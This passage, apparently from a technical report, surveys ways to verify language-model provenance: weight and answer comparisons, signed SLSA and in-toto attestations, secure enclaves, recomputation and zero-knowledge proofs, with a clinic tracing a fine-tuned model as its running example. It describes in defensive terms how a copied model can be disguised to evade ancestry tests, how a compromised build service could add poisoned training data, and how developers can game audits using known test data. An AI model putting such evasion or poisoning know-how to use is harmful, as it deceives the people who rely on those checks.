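None of these tests works on a model that runs only on its owner's servers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares answers instead. The auditor sends the same short random prompts to the suspect, its possible parent and several unrelated control models, then counts how often the suspect's answer begins with the same token as each other model's answer. The suspect counts as derived only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

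Suppose the suspect agrees with the laboratory's model on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 310. A difference that large would almost never arise by chance. If the suspect had agreed with the closest control on 410, the auditor would have no case, even though the suspect's agreement with the laboratory's model would still be 42%.

The researchers tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the models that the test flagged really were derived, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived ones. The tests compare as follows:

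| Test | What the auditor needs | Results | Resistance to disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact | Both sets of weights, with the same architecture | Found all 69 related pairs | Fails if somebody reorders the neurons |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust | Both sets of weights; architectures may differ | Found all 69 related pairs | Survived the retraining of individual layers |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from both models and from controls | Missed 10% to 20% of derived models; 5% to 10% of its flags were wrong | Assumes that nobody is trying to evade it |

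The share of flags that are wrong could be much higher in practice, because it depends on how many of the tested models are derived. Suppose a test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. If a regulator checks 1,000 models and only 10 are derived, the test will flag about eight or nine of those and ten unrelated ones.

Similar answers are also an unreliable sign of ancestry. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls tests based on such similarity "not always reliable". Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did. Nikolić and colleagues warn that unrelated models trained on similar data may agree by coincidence.

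*Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that needs next-token probabilities from the possible parent but only text from the suspect. It would suit a case like Composer 2, because anyone can compute those probabilities from Kimi K2.5's published weights. But this test also assumes that the suspect's owner isn't filtering or altering the answers, so an auditor who can get the suspect's weights should use them instead.

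### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

The accusation against Upstage in South Korea's national competition shows how a weight comparison can go wrong. Seokhyun Ko, the head of Sionic AI, compared Upstage's Solar Open 100B with Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air and found suspiciously similar LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values passing through each layer.

Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, called the similarity a statistical illusion, Digital Today reported. According to The Asia Business Daily, he compared the accusation to complaining that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Kim also said that the models' tokenizers shared only about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar's vocabulary, while related tokenizers usually share more than 70%.

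The disputed weights make up about 0.0004% of the model, and the accusation did not cover the other 99.9996%. Kim also argued that this small share showed the rest of the model was completely different from other models, which does not follow.

Kim was right, though, that LayerNorm weights look alike in any language model. Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later confirmed this in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains that these weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive. Any two sets therefore point in roughly the same direction. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, even though one rises where the other falls.

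Sionic AI subtracted each set's average and compared what was left, much as Thakur and Khoury remove the part that trained models share. The similarity between Solar and GLM fell from as much as 0.99 to about 0.01. GLM and INTELLECT-3, a model openly fine-tuned from GLM, still scored about 1.0. Phi, an unrelated Microsoft model, scored about 0.02 against both Solar and GLM, so by this measure Solar was no closer to GLM than Phi was.

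The reanalysis removed the evidence for the accusation, but did not prove that Solar was independent. Sionic AI acknowledged that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to tell whether it was, and recommended methods that cover more of the model. The training logs and checkpoints that Upstage disclosed were better evidence that it had trained Solar itself.

Lee (2026), in *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?*, reported an almost identical figure for Naver Cloud, which the ministry disqualified from the same competition. The cosine similarity between Naver's vision encoder and Alibaba's was 99.51%. This time the similarity did reflect a shared origin, and Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder. An encoder's weights are mostly large matrices of positive and negative numbers, so unrelated encoders would normally score close to zero. A score of 99% can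 therefore be strong evidence of shared ancestry for these weights, even though it can be meaningless for other groups of weights.

The Asia Business Daily reported that the government let teams in that competition use open-source designs but required them to show that they had reinitialised the weights and retrained them on their own data. That requirement is close to what these tests check.

### What a match adds to a card or signature

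If the company names the laboratory's model as the base on its model card, a match supports that statement without anyone having to trust the company. If the company claims on the card that it trained the model from scratch, a match is strong evidence against that claim. Thakur and Khoury warn against treating a score as a legal verdict, and want investigators to combine it with release records and human review.

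A low score is much weaker evidence, because a copied model can be altered to hide its ancestry. Thakur and Khoury altered a copy of a small network until its score matched that of an unrelated model, and this increased its error by 1.5%. A company that wanted to hide where its model came from might accept that increase.

A match can also link the laboratory's signature on its base model to the company's signature on the clinical model. An auditor could publish a signed result listing the hashes of both models, the score, the test version and the unrelated models used for calibration. Anyone with the files could then repeat the comparison.

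The test can't show which model was derived from the other, but the signatures can help. If Sigstore's log contains the laboratory's signature from March and the company has no record of its weights before September, the company probably copied the laboratory's model. Both models may instead have started from a third model that neither card mentions, so the auditor should also test older public models of the same architecture.

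## Joining the records with signed attestations

An auditor has to infer a model's ancestry from its weights only if nobody reliably recorded it when the model was made. When the company fine-tuned the laboratory's model, it could have signed an attestation giving the hash of the finished model and the hashes of everything that went into it. The laboratory and the volunteer could have done the same for their own steps. One party's output was the next party's input, so its hash would appear in both attestations. The clinic could then follow the matching hashes from its own file back to the base model.

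### A statement for the clinical model

Software companies already have a format for such statements in Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software while developers turn source code into a finished program, a process called a build. Google (2023) argued that training a model is also a kind of build, so the same format can describe it.

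SLSA recommends in-toto statements, the format that OMS uses for its manifests, and SLSA specifies what the claim in each statement has to include. Here is a simplified statement for the company's model, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```
subject:
  example-health/clinical-30b             7c1e04ab
buildType: fine-tune a language model
externalParameters:
  passes through the data: 3
  random seed: 4127
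resolvedDependencies:
  example-lab/base-30b (parent model)     3fa9d210
  clinical-notes, cleaned (data)          b86d1f57
  training script and settings (code)     e40c7a93
  system image (environment)              19d2ee68
builder: example-cloud training service
finishedOn: 2026-05-14
```

The external parameters are values the company chose for this run, and the resolved dependencies are the files the run used. SLSA recommends moving settings into a file where possible, because one hash then covers all of them. The builder is the service that ran the job, and in this example it also signs the statement.

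To trace its file, the clinic does the following:

1. It computes the root hash of its own folder, a41f9e07, and finds the volunteer's signed statement about that hash. The statement lists 7c1e04ab as the source of the quantized file.
2. It looks up the statement above, whose subject is 7c1e04ab, and checks that the signature belongs to a training service it trusts. The parent model is 3fa9d210.
3. It looks up the laboratory's statement about 3fa9d210. This one lists datasets and code but no parent model, so the chain ends there.

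The clinic has to hash only its own 15 gigabytes and never needs to download the two larger models.

The model card and the training transcript can join the same chain. A separately signed card would already include 7c1e04ab, and the company can list the transcript's hash among the build's by-products, a field SLSA provides for logs and similar files. If the laboratory later announces a flaw in 3fa9d210, everyone with that hash in their chain can learn within minutes that the flaw may affect them.

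### How far to trust the builder

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A statement of how the build happened, possibly unsigned or incomplete | Against honest mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the statement | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates each run and keeps its signing key away from the customer's code | Against tampering during the build |

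If the company fine-tunes the model on its own workstation and the software writes an unsigned statement, the statement is at level 1 and anyone could forge it. At level 2, the company uses a hosted training service. A forger then has to mount a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one, so according to SLSA this level should deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs. At level 3, the company's training script can't access the key that signs the statement.

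At Level 3, SLSA requires a complete list of the external parameters but only a best effort to list the inputs, which it calls dependencies. A training script might therefore download a second dataset halfway through the run without the service recording it.

Each level also covers only one build, so a level 3 model can have a parent with no provenance. SLSA deliberately limits levels this way because otherwise no build could reach a level until all its dependencies had.

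Sigstore has published a demonstration of SLSA for models, in which users have to trust the build service instead of the model's trainer. Its promise that users can check claims themselves is therefore too optimistic. The clinic may still be better off, since it probably knows more about a large cloud provider than about the company. The benefit is much smaller if a laboratory trains on its own cluster, because the builder and the trainer are then the same organisation.

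### Bills of materials and content credentials

CycloneDX and SPDX are widely used standards for bills of materials, the inventories of a product's parts. Both can describe models and datasets as well as software. They are useful for finding known vulnerabilities and licence problems. A bill of materials for the clinical model would therefore include the laboratory's licence and the version of every software library, neither of which SLSA requires.

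Developers haven't agreed whether to record a parent model in the bill of materials, the SLSA provenance or both. Recording it in both takes little extra work and lets a checker compare the hashes in the two records.

C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that SPDX 2.3 bills of materials are unsigned, so an attacker can change even the checksums in them. The publisher therefore has to sign the bill of materials separately, for example as another in-toto statement.

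The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is better known for signed labels that record how a photograph or video was made and edited. Its guidance applies the same labels to models. The label for a fine-tuned model or an adapter lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, each with its hash.

C2PA also suggests giving every checkpoint a label that lists the previous checkpoint and the training data. These labels would give a rough outline of a training transcript, but not enough detail to retrain a segment. Labels can also extend to a model's outputs, because a generated image can list the model as an ingredient.

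SLSA provenance is the most useful of these records for the clinic because it describes a particular training run and identifies who ran it. A bill of materials would be more useful to a company worried about licences.

### Recording every step automatically

Developers who had to write these statements by hand would make mistakes and forget steps. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel prototype that writes them automatically. It hashes everything that enters or leaves each step, monitors the step while it runs, and signs the resulting record with a key from secure hardware. A public log stores the records.

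Atlas also links the statements to one another by including in each record the hash of the statement about every input, as well as the hash of the input itself. If the laboratory replaced its statement about 3fa9d210 with one that lists different training data, the model's own hash wouldn't change, so the company's link in the simpler chain would match either version. In Atlas, the company's record would match only the original statement, because it contains that statement's hash.

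Training took less than 8% longer in all of the tests, mostly because of creating the records. At that rate, a fine-tuning run that normally takes a day would take up to two hours more. Caching and parallel processing cut verification time by up to half.

Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary. They fine-tuned BERT, a small, older language model, and a search-ranking model that has versions built on 2-billion-weight models. The 8% figure is therefore only a rough guide for a model with 30 billion weights. The secure hardware they used also had limited support for GPUs, which do most of the computation in training.

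Atlas assumes that the developer may be dishonest and try to hide a dependency. Its records should reveal an undeclared file that enters a monitored step. But if the company mixed the original notes into the dataset on a laptop beforehand, Atlas would record only the hash of the mixture.

### A gate for incoming models

An organisation that downloads models every day needs software to check all these statements. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that a model must pass before an organisation fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate looks for two sets of claims:

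- Training claims cover the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the type of hardware, and the record of the run with the hashes of its outputs.
- Release claims cover the model's identity and hash, its file format, any code inside it, the results of malware scans and basic tests, and the permissions it needs, such as access to the network.

The developer signs the training claims as in-toto statements and puts the release claims in a CycloneDX bill of materials. The gate checks the signatures, scans the files and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model.

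The gate quarantines a model with missing claims instead of blocking it. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a checkpoint with no signer, in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing and how to fix it, such as converting the file to a safer format. If the organisation also tries the model in an isolated environment and sees unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it. Quarantine is a sensible default while so few models come with provenance, because employees would soon bypass a gate that rejected nearly everything.

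Tan and colleagues have planned an evaluation but have no results yet. They intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They will measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on that measure, so the false alarms they plan to count on harmless models will matter just as much. They concede that scanning files can't reliably find a subtle backdoor.

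### What products support today

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models. It doesn't sort products into them, but its definitions suggest the following:

| Level | What a user can check | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The files are the ones that the signer approved | The standard signing tool and NVIDIA's NGC catalogue |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Signed links connect the model to its parents and other dependencies | Prototypes such as Atlas |
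| 3. Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Detailed signed claims about development, which software compares with the user's rules | Demonstrations and designs such as Tan and colleagues' gate |

The products that model publishers use are therefore at level 1. CoSAI says the signing tool's developers aim to support signed provenance in future releases. The later levels also need cooperation between organizations. If the company reaches level 3 but the laboratory only signs its files, the chain for the clinical model still stops at the laboratory's signature.

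Sun and Evans (2026), two researchers at Dell, said in October that AI models are still not covered by SLSA, in-toto and bills of materials. They presented a working pipeline that combines existing tools, including SLSA and Sigstore, and detects steps that are unverified or out of order. This suggests that the tools can work together inside one company, but getting a laboratory, a company and an anonymous volunteer to use compatible records is harder.

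The research is at a similar stage. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how to put responsible AI principles into practice, including through provenance records and automatic gates. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

### A proposed standard from data to answers

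*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain, with signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantization, the deployment on a server and each answer the model produces. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so a clinic that used an online service could in principle trace a single answer back to the training data.

The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one person's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it. The first version (00) appeared on 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October, and no later version seems to have followed. It is not an IETF standard or a sound basis for a product.

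The draft also has gaps that matter for the clinic. The record for the weights has a field for the training data but none for a parent model, so the company would have nowhere to name the laboratory's model. For quantized models, Sharif suggests rejecting files whose rounding errors exceed a limit. Liu and Tsai's attack shows why repeating the quantization exactly is a better check.

### What the links catch

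As with a signed model card, the company can't quietly change its statement, for example to list a different dataset, after a complaint, because a public log would contain both versions with their dates.

Links also expose contradictions. If the volunteer claims to have quantized 7c1e04ab but the company says it never released a model with that hash, one of them is wrong. A hospital could sign a statement about the notes it supplied, and the company's records would have to match it. Because every statement has a signer, the clinic knows whom to ask about each step.

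All of these checks compare one record with another, so a statement that was false from the start will pass if the other records agree with it, as four cases show.

Suppose first that the company merged its model with a competitor's before publishing it, and left the competitor's model out of the statement. Every signature and hash would still be valid, so checking them would not reveal the omission. This is worse than a visible break in the chain. If the company lists 3fa9d210 but the laboratory has never published a statement about it, the clinic at least knows where the record stops.

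A build service could make omissions harder by cutting off network access during training and listing every file it supplied. SLSA is considering such requirements for a possible level 4. The weight comparisons that Thakur, Khoury and others developed offer an independent check, though a merged model with several parents may be hard to check this way.

Somebody could also delete a statement. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean argues against covering the other statements with the model's main signature, because adding a new test result could then invalidate that signature. Users should instead require certain statements from certain signers to be present. Otherwise, a deleted statement looks the same as one that nobody ever wrote.

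In the second case, a respectable company signs something false. Sharif's sample record for training data includes a field called "all_licensed" with the value "true". A developer can write "true" there without reading any licences, and the signature will still be valid. The clinical company could also sign the statement that its notes contain no names, and the clinic would still have to trust the company that this was true.

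The third case is a compromised build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, which SLSA cites, attackers broke into a software company's build system and inserted malicious behaviour into each build. Somebody who controlled the training service could similarly add 300 poisoned notes after the service hashed the clean dataset. The statement would list b86d1f57 and have a genuine signature, even though the model had also learned from the poisoned notes.

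CoSAI argues that attackers would have to compromise several parties, such as the build system and the signing system, to hide their involvement. That helps only if the signing system does its own checks. If it signs whatever the build system submits, an attacker who controls the build system doesn't need to compromise the signing system.

A second build on an independent machine would be a stronger defence. SLSA warns that the two machines must be independent, since machines that run the same software can share a weakness. A second build is far more practical for quantization than for fine-tuning.

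In the last case, the dataset's hash is public but its content is secret. The clinic can see that the company trained on the dataset with hash b86d1f57, but a hash looks random whatever the data contains, so the clinic can't tell from it whether the dataset is full of patients' names.

Anyone allowed to see the notes, such as an auditor, can still use the hash to confirm that the dataset under inspection is the one in the statement. The company could also sign a separate statement for the cleaning step, listing the original notes and the cleaning program as inputs and b86d1f57 as the output. If a single hospital had supplied all the notes, it could run the program on its own copy, compare the hash and search the result for names. If several hospitals had supplied them, the company would have to hash each hospital's share separately.

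A Merkle tree allows a more limited check. If the dataset has 50,000 notes, the company can prove that one of them is included by revealing at most 16 other hashes, or 512 bytes, because 16 doublings are enough to cover 50,000. It's harder to prove that a note is absent, since changing one comma changes its hash. The company should also add a random number to each note before hashing it, because otherwise someone who guessed the wording of a short note might confirm the guess from its hash.

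### When the threat of punishment works

Supporters of signed claims accept that signers can lie. CoSAI replies that a liar loses users' trust. That argument is reasonable when the lie is likely to be discovered and the signer has something to lose.

Suppose cleaning the notes properly would cost the company $200,000, and there is a 5% chance that anyone would discover it hadn't done so. Honesty is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $200,000 ÷ 0.05, or $4 million. A company that would lose all its hospital contracts might lose that much. The volunteer, who can open a new account for free, faces almost no penalty.

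Signatures mainly affect what happens after the discovery, because the company can't deny having made the claim. CoSAI goes further and says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" if something goes wrong. That is hard to believe, because although a signature can show that a fault arose after release, a signed false statement is evidence against the company that signed it.

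To make discovery more likely, someone with access has to check the cleaned notes. The hospitals could put a right to inspect them into their contract, or pay an auditor to examine a random sample. If this raised the chance of discovery from 5% to 50%, a penalty of just over $400,000 would be enough. But the punishment would still come after the harm, and knowing who signed the statement does little for a patient whose name has already appeared in the model's output.

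## Proving training steps with secure hardware, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs

Before release, the company could instead give the hospitals evidence that it trained the model as described. It could train on secure hardware that signs a record of what ran, let an independent auditor repeat the training, or produce a mathematical proof that the calculations were correct. These methods are meant to give more certainty than the statistical checks on a training transcript. They differ in cost, in how large a model they can handle, and in whom the hospitals still have to trust.

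### Training inside a secure processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an area of a processor where outside software, including the operating system, can't read or change what happens. The processor hashes the program that starts in the enclave and can sign a statement containing that hash with a key the manufacturer has certified. Someone who trusts the manufacturer can then tell which program produced a result, even on a machine whose owner they don't trust.

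Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used enclaves to produce model cards with entries that readers can check. Laminator creates a training entry as follows:

1. The developer starts an approved training program in an enclave.
2. The program reads the training data, the model's design and the settings, and hashes each file as it reads it.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
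4. The processor signs a statement that contains these hashes and the hash of the program itself.
5. A reader's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the program is on a list of programs approved to make this kind of claim, and then adds the entry to the model card.

For a fine-tuned model, the inputs would also include the base model's weights. The entry would then link the laboratory's model, 3fa9d210, to the company's, 7c1e04ab, without anyone having to trust the company's claim that they are linked.

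Other Laminator programs measure the make-up of a dataset, such as the share of women in it, or test a finished model. To support its 94% figure, the company could run its drug test in an enclave and publish a signed score with the hashes of the model and the test set, while keeping the patients' cases private. The hospitals would still want somebody they trust to examine the test set and sign its hash, because the company could have picked easy cases.

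Laminator's hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the time the same training took in an enclave on an ordinary processor. That figure leaves out the largest slowdown, which comes from training in such an enclave instead of on a GPU. The largest model had 14.7 million weights, and training it on about 12,000 small photographs of faces took nearly 11 hours, while a GPU could do the same job in minutes.

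An entry also confirms only that a particular program ran. If a program meant to protect people's privacy has a bug, the enclave will still sign the result.

### Security chips, GPUs and stolen keys

Aguirre and Millet's system, AICert, can cover training on GPUs. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that most servers already have. As the machine starts, the chip records hashes of the firmware and important system files. A signed bill of materials then links the training code, settings and data to the finished weights. Unlike an enclave, the chip doesn't isolate the running program, so a checker also has to trust that the recorded software is secure.

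AICert was a proof of concept in July 2024. It worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data publicly available online, which rules out clinical notes. No third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that a checker could confirm that the training "did not introduce any backdoors", but they admit that the project doesn't yet address poisoned data. The second statement is more accurate, because a record of which data went into a model can't show that the data was harmless.

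Enclaves can also work with GPUs. In the design in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and an enclave on the main processor repeats a random sample of them. Newer NVIDIA GPUs can run in a secure mode themselves. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report for the checker, and the hardware encrypts the connections between them and among the GPUs.

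The slowdown from this can be small. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Those figures are for answering questions, though, and the slowdown in training may be different.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) considers scale the main limitation, because secure GPUs could not yet work together on one job. The Blackwell paper, from August, describes systems in which they can. But a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and a checker would need evidence about every machine and the network between them. The company's fine-tuning run is a much better candidate because it might fit on a single machine.

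All of this evidence depends on the signing keys inside the chips. Anyone who extracted one could sign a statement about a training run that never happened. Researchers with physical access to a machine have broken the protections of some widely used secure processors. The makers have generally replied that they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks, and that data centres have to provide physical security.

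That reply is reasonable when a cloud customer is worried about hackers, but less reassuring when the company whose honesty is in doubt owns the machine. The hospitals should therefore ask the company to train at a cloud provider that has no stake in the result.

### Receipts for single answers

If the clinic uses an online service, secure hardware could also help it find out which model is answering. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes that a program in an enclave sign a receipt for every answer. The receipt includes the time and hashes of the model, the question, the answer and the processor's signed report on the enclave. The clinic can send a random number with its question, and the receipt must include that number, so the service can't reuse an old receipt.

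The clinic would hash its own question and the answer it received, and compare the hashes with the receipt. If the model's hash was a41f9e07, the clinic could then follow the signed statements back to the laboratory.

Tsyrulnikov acknowledges that the hashes in a receipt show which question and answer the program recorded, but not that the model produced that answer. The model's hash doesn't prove that the program loaded those weights. To be sure of either, the clinic would have to know what the program in the enclave does, or trust somebody who had examined it. The processor's report also usually dates from when the program started, which may be long before the answer.

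The biggest gap for language models is that this version covers only the enclave on the main processor, so the service could do the real work on a GPU that nobody has checked. The proposal forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in its secure mode. The proposal is an Internet-Draft that expires on 6 January 2027, so services have no settled standard to adopt yet.

In Laminator's tests, signing each answer in hardware took about 30 milliseconds. That was longer than some of the tiny models needed to answer, so the total time rose by between 39% and almost 4,000%. Using the hardware to certify an ordinary software key once, and then signing answers with that key, reduced the increase to between 17% and 117%. For a language model that takes several seconds to summarise a patient's record, an extra 30 milliseconds would hardly matter.

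### Repeating the training on another machine

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh propose an alternative to hardware evidence in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), partly because a key stolen from a single GPU could make such evidence worthless. They call their method optimistic because the client accepts the trainer's model unless somebody challenges it. An auditor who challenges it repeats the whole training run and has to show exactly where the trainer went wrong.

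The trainer's and auditor's runs must give identical weights, so the method has to handle rounding differences between GPUs. Suppose the trainer's GPU calculates 1.2349999 and the auditor's calculates 1.2350001. Rounding to two decimals gives 1.23 on one machine and 1.24 on the other, and the two models diverge from there. To prevent this, the trainer records "down" in a log, and the auditor follows the log and also rounds down to 1.23.

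The auditor can't copy the trainer's rounding direction every time, though. If the trainer rounds 1.2300001 down to 1.23, an auditor who got 1.2299999 and also rounded down would get 1.22. The trainer therefore records a direction only for results near the halfway point between two rounded values, and both machines round everything else to the nearest value.

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers, rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits and writes the log.
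2. At regular intervals, the trainer hashes the weights. These hashes form a Merkle tree, which has a single hash at the top.
3. The auditor receives the data, settings, random numbers and log, repeats the training and builds a second tree.
4. If the top hashes match, the trainer passes. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes further down the trees until they find the first checkpoint that doesn't match.
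5. A judge repeats only the training just before that checkpoint and sees who is right.

The search in step 4 is fast because each comparison halves the part of the run that could contain the first fault. If a run has a million training steps and a hash after each, about 20 comparisons narrow the search to one step, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge then has to repeat only that step.

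Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights whichever of three types of NVIDIA GPU the trainer and auditor each used. They trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times the normal time and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times, much less than OPEN-1B's fivefold slowdown.

The size of the log is the main obstacle for larger models. For GPT-2, the log was about 18 megabytes per step after compression, and each step covered only 512 tokens. At the same rate per token, a run of 20 trillion tokens would need a log of about 700 petabytes, 50 times the size of 1,000 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. Training a model that large would also produce much more log data per token than training GPT-2. Almost all of the log is unnecessary, since the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step,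 but nobody can yet predict which corrections will be needed.

This method works if at least one auditor is honest. The client can hire several, and the judge will rule against an auditor who invents a fault. But auditors see both the data and the weights, so the hospitals would have to let another organisation read the clinical notes.

The trainer could try to abuse the log by choosing the rounding direction wherever the two GPUs disagree. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer very little freedom, because every model reachable this way still comes from the declared data and settings. They leave a full analysis of this attack to later work, along with training across many machines, which the largest models require.

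### Proving every training step

With a zero-knowledge proof, the company wouldn't have to show the notes to anybody. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives three requirements for such a proof: an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, nobody can prove a false one, and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

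These proofs usually start with a commitment, a value that fixes some data without revealing it. The company commits to the starting weights and the notes, so it can't replace either afterwards. It then rewrites the training calculations as equations in whole numbers, which proof systems can handle. For each training step, it proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the chosen batch. Finally, it combines the proofs into one that the hospitals can check quickly.

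The hospitals have to trust the cryptography and the software, but not a chip maker or an auditor. However, the proofs take an enormous amount of computing. Kaizen, which proves complete training steps, needs about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, so proving 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days. Srivastava and colleagues needed about 6 seconds per step to train and audit a similar network by recomputation.

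*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reduces the work by proving only the training of an adapter while the base model stays fixed. The developer first publishes hashes of the base model, the dataset and the training rules. Each proof shows that a batch came from this dataset and that the adapter changed as the rules require. The developer can also hide which examples were in the batch.

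They report 16.8 seconds of proving per step, or 31.2 seconds for adapters twice as large. Combining 10,000 proofs took less than nine minutes on four GPUs. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under 200 milliseconds. The simplified arithmetic made the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction errors) by 2% to 3%.

If these figures are right, this is the method the company needs, because the company could prove that its adapter came from training model 3fa9d210 on dataset b86d1f57 without any outsider having to read the notes. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days, or less with several machines.

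However, the figures are surprisingly good. zkLLMPoT, a newer system for proving a model's test score, takes 41 to 59 seconds to prove a single calculation of the output of a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights for 512 tokens, without any training. Akgül and colleagues used batches with 256 times as many tokens (64 examples, each padded to 2,048 tokens). A much smaller base model might partly explain the figures, but another team should reproduce the result before a hospital relies on it.

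### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, published in October, avoid the cost of proving the training by leaving it out. The "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", but the proof concerns only the finished model:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores will pass.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test passages.
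4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights give the stated score.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. A proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check a proof in less than half a second. The trainer also has to commit to the weights, but only once, which takes about two minutes per billion weights. For the company's 30-billion-weight model, that would be a little over an hour.

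Liang and colleagues calculated these times by timing each part of the proof separately on artificial data and adding the results. A complete proof for a real model may take longer.

Any weights that reach the score can produce a valid zkLLMPoT proof, so the proof isn't evidence of lineage. It would be equally valid if the company had fine-tuned the laboratory's model, copied a competitor's or trained on the original notes with the patients' names in them. The system can also prove that a model does better than an earlier one on the same passages, but this doesn't show that one descends from the other. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a guarantee of provenance.

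It comes closest with a test for memorization. A hospital could submit a passage from an original note and ask for the model's loss on it. An unusually low loss would be a hint that the model had trained on that passage.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Whom or what the checker has to trust | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | The chip maker and whoever approved the program | 14.7 million weights | At most 0.32% more than training in an enclave |
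| Recomputation with rounding logs | At least one auditor, who sees the data and weights | 117 million weights | 1.2 to 1.4 times the normal time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Kaizen | The cryptography and software | 10.1 million weights | About 15 minutes per training step |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | The cryptography and software | Adapters only | 17 to 31 seconds per training step |
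| zkLLMPoT (no evidence about training) | The cryptography and software | 13 billion weights, estimated from parts | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

Secure hardware is the most practical choice for the company today. Fine-tuning on a cloud provider's secure GPUs would keep the notes private and probably take only slightly longer. Recomputation makes sense for a small model if the hospitals already trust an auditor with their notes.

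### Committing to the model before the test

In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the passages. Many other schemes get this order wrong or don't specify it. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine schemes for certifying a model's accuracy, fairness or privacy, and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable only if the auditor used public test data, but the papers that proposed them envisaged auditors doing so.

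Although the cryptography in these schemes is sound, a developer who knows the audit data in advance can choose training data that makes the model do well on the audit data and badly on other cases. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on new cases of the same kind. The main experiments used decision trees, a simple type of model, but preliminary ones suggest that neural networks are vulnerable too. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data regularly failed to reveal the manipulation.

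Secure hardware has the same problem. If the company knew the drug test in advance, an enclave would still sign the 94%. The figure would be accurate for that test but could be far too high for the clinic's patients.

The solution is for the company to commit to its weights before the auditor chooses the test cases, and then to prove its score on them. An ordinary model signature can serve as the commitment. Once a public log contains the company's signature on 7c1e04ab, the company can't switch to other weights unnoticed, and the auditor can start choosing cases. The auditor needs new cases for every audit, because the company has already seen the old ones.

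Even with the correct order, a certificate covers only the cases in the test, including in the schemes that resisted the attack. To reach a broader conclusion, the auditor has to randomly sample enough cases from the kind of notes that clinics actually write.

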